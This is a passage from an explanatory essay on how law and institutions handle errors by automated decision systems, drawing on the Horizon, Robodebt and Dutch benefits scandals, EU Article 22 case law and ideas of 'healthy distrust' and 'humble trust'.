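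The British Post Office's Horizon software made accounting errors. From around 2000 it kept the accounts of branches run by subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed and had to cover any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office assumed the subpostmaster had taken or lost it. More than 700 subpostmasters faced prosecution, according to *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022), and many others paid because they could not prove they hadn't stolen the money.

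In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of remaining convictions in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless kept insisting that its data was accurate, and it prosecuted people over false shortfalls that the bugs had created.

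A legal rule made this easier. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that the computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A subpostmaster could hardly do so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, held the records of its errors. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

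### Who has to prove the computer wrong

Each of these public bodies had some reason to ask questions, such as a mismatch between two records or an unexplained shortfall, but officials treated that reason as almost conclusive. The affected person then had to prove them wrong, which often required documents she had thrown away or never been able to see.

Even if a computer is usually right, its general accuracy is poor evidence about the decisions people dispute, because people don't appeal at random. In the invented benefits office, 1,650 of the algorithm's 2,000 refusals are correct, so a tribunal that presumed every refusal correct would be right 82.5 percent of the time if it saw them all. But suppose that 70 of the 350 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 33 of the 1,650 who were rightly refused. Then 70 of the 103 appeals, or about 68 percent, are justified, and a tribunal that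 always sided with the algorithm would get most of them wrong.

Making the office prove everything would cause problems too, since only the claimant may know about a second job. It seems fairer to ask each side for the evidence it can get most easily. The claimant can supply her payslip, while the office can show what figure the algorithm read from it and how often the algorithm misreads such documents. Robodebt did badly by this standard because the department had legal powers to get information from employers but left recipients to get it themselves.

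### Notice, explanation and appeal

A claimant can't contest a decision that she doesn't know about or understand. Many Robodebt letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Responding could also be risky. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's yearly figure, which was often correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average it and send them a bill.

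The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, when and how they automate decisions, and that they make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require privacy policies to describe certain automated decisions. But few people read a privacy policy before claiming benefits, so a sentence in the refusal letter saying the decision was automated would probably help more.

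In Europe, people can also demand an explanation. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

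This kind of explanation would let the claimant with the misread payslip see the mistake at once. It would be less useful when the method itself is wrong. A clear account of averaging would have shown Robodebt recipients what the department had done, but they would still have needed a lawyer to tell them it was unlawful.

An appeal can correct one decision and leave the practice unchanged. The Australian tribunal decided some people's cases correctly, but the department could ignore its reasoning in everyone else's. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing first-instance decisions that raise important legal points. Publication wouldn't have been enough in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court itself accepted the harsh interpretation for years. Appeals also take confidence and energy, which people who have just lost their income may not have.

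Collective action lets people share the cost of a lawyer and shows a court how many people have the same problem. It also forced a change in two of these cases. But the sums that reach individuals can be small. Field reports in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that more than half the payments from the first Robodebt class action were under 300 dollars, and a quarter were under 50. The 555 subpostmasters who sued the Post Office settled for 57.75 million pounds in 2019, but about four-fifths of it went on legal and funding costs, and the state later had to set up a further compensation scheme for them.

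A public auditor could find wrong decisions without waiting for anyone to complain. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and the usability of the systems. But Australia already had an Ombudsman, a privacy regulator and an appeals tribunal, and the scheme continued despite all three. A new body would need to recheck its own sample of decisions against the law, because an auditor who relies on the department's explanations can be misled, as the Ombudsman was.

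### What European law lets people refuse

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A benefits office would usually depend on such a law, so whether a claimant can refuse the algorithm depends largely on the legislation their parliament has passed.

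The office could try to get around the word "solely" in the article by having Anna, the caseworker who accepts everything, sign each refusal. The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, having made no decision, would not have owed her one.

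By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to the office's algorithm even though Anna signs the letters. The court didn't say how closely people must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so an office that reverses one refusal in fifty might still argue that its caseworkers make the decisions.

It is doubtful that Article 22 would have helped much in the three scandals, even if it had applied to all of them. It fits Robodebt best, because the software often raised debts without human involvement. In the Netherlands, the score selected people for scrutiny, but a harsh rule produced the debts. Horizon kept accounts and made no decisions about anyone, but prosecutors and courts used its records as proof, and a right to refuse automated decisions gives little protection against that use.

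Lawmakers have also moved towards allowing more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22 so that organisations can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's article as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but they would have weaker grounds for objecting to the automation itself.

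### Healthy distrust

These rights help little unless somebody suspects that a decision is wrong. Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean an appropriate careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. It is partly reasoned and partly a feeling that something isn't right. Because it concerns how people use a system, it can be justified even if the system meets every official requirement, as with the health insurer's certified risk score.

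Psychologists have described distrust in three ways. Some treat it as the opposite of trust, while others add a neutral zone in which a suspicious person looks for more information. Paaßen and colleagues broadly favour a third model, which treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes that a person can hold at once. For example, a caseworker might trust the algorithm with ordinary payslips but distrust it with those of delivery workers. On a questionnaire with a single scale, he might tick "medium trust", which wouldn't describe his attitude to either kind of payslip.

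Distrust also has to be based on something the person trusts. The student in the averaging example can distrust her bill because she trusts her own memory of the months without work. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis relies on her experience of the disease. Someone who learns only that the office considers her "high risk" has nothing to compare this with, so she may feel uneasy without being able to say why. This is another reason to give people explanations, even if some make them trust the system less.

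Paaßen and colleagues admit that people can't always act on their distrust. Workplace rules may require them to follow a system's output, and welfare claimants may have to use the system to apply. Robodebt supports this point, because the averaging continued for almost three years after January 2017, when newspapers and social media were already full of stories about wrong debts. Distrust was widespread and justified, but it changed little until a court supported the recipients.

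Distrust can also do harm. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it helps people notice false information but also leads them to reject true information. They ask how long an institution should have to wait for everyone to stop being distrustful before using a beneficial system. They answer that past discrimination and surveillance justify some delay while people learn about the proposal and discuss it.

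Whether that answer is convincing depends on who loses from waiting. If distrust delays the benefits office's algorithm by a year, the office forgoes 1.25 million euros, but 50 fewer eligible people lose their benefits. If a patient rejects an accurate cancer test because she distrusts it, she may die as a result. Encouraging the same level of distrust in both cases would be a mistake.

### When the system wrongly distrusts people

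Knowles and colleagues are more concerned with the people whom systems wrongly mark as untrustworthy. They call a system distrustful if its owner has set it up mainly to avoid trusting the wrong people, such as borrowers who won't repay. Such a system will more often reject people who deserved to be trusted.

The betting rule for trust shows why, with the office now deciding whether to trust the claimant. Let *q* be the probability that a claimant qualifies, *P* the cost of wrongly paying someone and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing someone. Paying has the lower expected cost if *q* is above a threshold:

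*q* > *P*/(*P* + *R*)

If both mistakes count as 3,000 euros, the office should pay anyone who is more than 50 percent likely to qualify. If the manager counts only a tenth of the claimant's loss, because so few people appeal, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. If she counts a possible eviction as well and sets *R* at 9,000 euros, it falls to 25 percent. The algorithm's estimate of *q* can be the same in all three cases, so making the model more accurate won't determine how much benefit of the doubt a claimant should get.

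Knowles and colleagues add that an extreme threshold makes a system more likely to rely on weak signals, such as a missing signature, which may have little to do with honesty. The system's owner may also miss the errors. If officials already believe that many claimants cheat, a high number of refusals looks like proof that the system works. The people refused can't show that they would have used the money properly, so the records contain little evidence against that belief.

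They suggest that the public distrusts AI partly because people fear this treatment, and that repeated rejection can leave honest people resentful and demoralised. They present this as an exploratory theory and haven't tested it. People might distrust AI for other reasons, including news reports about systems that have never judged them, but the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on the theory. Their remedy is "humble trust", which means designing and using systems in a way that gives proper weight to the harm of wrongly distrusting someone. An office that took this approach would pay more people who don't qualify, and taxpayers could reasonably ask how much extra this would cost.

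### Whether a way out protects people or shifts the blame

Suppose the benefits office lets claimants tick a box on its form to request a human decision, without facing a long queue. Claimants would then have more choice about whether to risk the algorithm's mistakes. This seems an improvement, particularly for people whose circumstances are too unusual for a form. The Royal Commission likewise wanted people to have the option of dealing with the agency in person or by telephone as well as online.

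Being able to choose a caseworker over the algorithm would protect most claimants less than they might expect. Caseworkers also wrongly refuse people, so choosing one is worth only about 18 euros on average to someone who qualifies and knows nothing else about her chances. If seeing a caseworker meant waiting an extra week or taking an unpaid morning off work, she could sensibly choose the algorithm.

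She accepted only the difference in risk between the algorithm and a caseworker, though the office might be tempted to say she had accepted the whole risk if the algorithm then wrongly refused her. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 people for every 350 the algorithm wrongly refuses, so about six-sevenths of her risk would have existed with a caseworker too. She also had no say in the quality of either route.

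Australian officials made a similar argument about Robodebt. When the Ombudsman again questioned the legality of averaging in 2018, officials replied that they used it only when the recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Some of those people had moved house, and others had no payslips left. Many could not use that opportunity, yet the department treated their silence as a reason to bill them.

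An office can prevent this by giving up the right to use a claimant's choice between an algorithm and a caseworker against her. She should be able to switch to a caseworker after she sees the algorithm's decision, when she has a reason to distrust it. She should keep the same rights to appeal and compensation whichever route she chose. If she does nothing, the office should still have to show that its refusal was correct.
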